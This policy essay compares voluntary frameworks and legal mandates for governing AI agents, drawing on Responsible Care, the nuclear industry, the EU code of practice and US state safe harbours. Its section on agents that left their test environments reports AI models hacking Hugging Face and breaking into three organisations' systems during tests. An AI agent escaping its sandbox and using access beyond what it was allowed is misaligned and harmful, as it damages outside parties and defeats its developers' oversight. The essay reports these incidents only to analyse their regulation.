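Voluntary frameworks for agents resemble Responsible Care. They mostly specify practices instead of results, and a firm with risky agents has a particular reason to want the reputation that comes with joining. But the study has two limits here. It compares members of a voluntary programme with non-members, and both groups had to obey the same pollution laws, so it doesn't measure what a mandate would have achieved. A chemical plant's emissions are also much easier to count than an agent's mistakes.

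King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry, where a self-regulatory body backed by a government regulator inspected power plants. The body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Earlier research had credited this arrangement with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks. The chemical industry had moved in this direction by 2002, adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

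### Certificates and cybersecurity

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has the outside auditors that Responsible Care lacked. But a certificate shows that a company has a working management system, not that its emissions are below a certain level. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limit for buyers of AI.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework seems to offer a more direct comparison. It is voluntary for US companies, but a presidential order has required federal agencies to use it since 2017. A difference in security between companies and agencies could still reflect their budgets or the attackers they face. Comparing the same agencies before and after the order would be fairer, provided that someone had measured their security the same way throughout. Regulators should therefore collect baseline data on agents before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

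### A voluntary code for a legal duty

Some regimes combine voluntary and mandatory rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but describes how to meet legal duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the Commission, xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice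 confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, which saves paperwork and reduces legal uncertainty. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but has to find its own way to prove that it meets them.

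Firms that decline to sign the code are still bound by the duties behind it, which gives them a much stronger incentive to sign than a voluntary framework can offer alone. This also makes the number of signatures hard to interpret, since companies may have signed because they support the code or because it was the easiest way to comply. The code's main limit for agents is that it and the duties behind it cover only the underlying models.

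### Defences for firms that follow a framework

Some US states give firms that follow guidance a defence in court. An Ohio law from 2018 protects companies against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or a comparable one. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a related defence, but legislators postponed the Act the following year. State AI laws change often, so these provisions may have changed.

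A safe harbour, a legal defence for firms that follow a framework, is worth only as much as the legal losses it prevents. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 million case over its agent, and following a framework would halve that chance. The defence would then save it $10,000 a year on average, which might pay for a risk register but not for a clerk who checks every payment. The company also has a reason to spend that money on what a court will examine, which is mostly documents. A safe harbour would do more for safety if firms had to pass a test to qualify, such as showing that the agent's spending limit holds when somebody tries to break it.

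### Agents that left their test environments

The first major test of the AI Act's enforcement may concern agents. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the European Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

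In October, the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

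The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers conclude the Act can't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during a test, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

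Under the official's reading, two laboratories could run the same careless test, and only the one whose agent escaped would be held responsible. The lawyers' reading is clearer but leaves a large gap, since an agent with internet access can harm outsiders long before anyone sells it. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously fill that gap, because an escape is an accident, not a planned test. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

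The incidents happened even though both companies had signed the code of practice. The law may still have had some effect, since both reported to the Commission early. But they might have reported early without a legal duty, because a victim could have discovered the attack and made it public first.

### The case for guidance and the case for mandates

Voluntary guidance can be updated quickly. IMDA revised its framework for agents after four months, while the AI Act's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act entered into force. This speed is a serious advantage for a technology that changes every few months, but only if firms act on the revisions. Responsible Care shows that members can adopt a long list of practices without improving faster than other firms.

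Guidance can also be more detailed than legislation. IMDA can recommend particular permissions and approval steps, while legislators have to write duties that suit thousands of different systems. The EU code weakens this argument because it supplements a legal duty with detailed advice.

There is less evidence on learning. The chemical industry's association held thousands of meetings a year at which firms could exchange methods, yet its members showed no advantage. But firms that reported under the Hiroshima Process said that writing the report was useful, and the lessons may also spread to firms that never join. Firms may also be more candid in a voluntary setting, because admitting a problem is less likely to lead to a fine. The British data protection regulator audited providers of AI hiring tools with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted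 at least in part (ICO, 2024). The regulator could have used its legal powers if they had refused, so their cooperation was not purely voluntary.

The main argument for mandates is that they can reach firms that don't volunteer, including careless ones that never would. Only 160 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1996, although those firms were large and owned about a third of the facilities. Local Law 144 lost much of the advantage of being mandatory by letting employers decide whether it applied to them. Legislators could reduce this problem in rules for AI agents by basing duties on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether an agent can make payments, instead of on how much weight a manager gives its advice.

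Verification and sanctions also worked less well in New York than they should in principle. The city could check employers' compliance and fine them, but its reviewers found one problem where the state's found 17, and an employer with a bad audit could still be better off hiding it. Oversight worked better in the nuclear industry, which had expert inspectors and a regulator that could close a plant. Few regulators have that kind of expertise in AI agents yet, so a broad mandate could easily produce more paperwork than inspection.

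A mandate limited to reporting looks more promising. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because US law made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. A similar law could require firms to report serious incidents with their agents, while advice on preventing them stayed voluntary and changed as often as necessary. Firms would also have to report how many tasks their agents performed, since a failure rate can't be calculated from the number of incidents alone.
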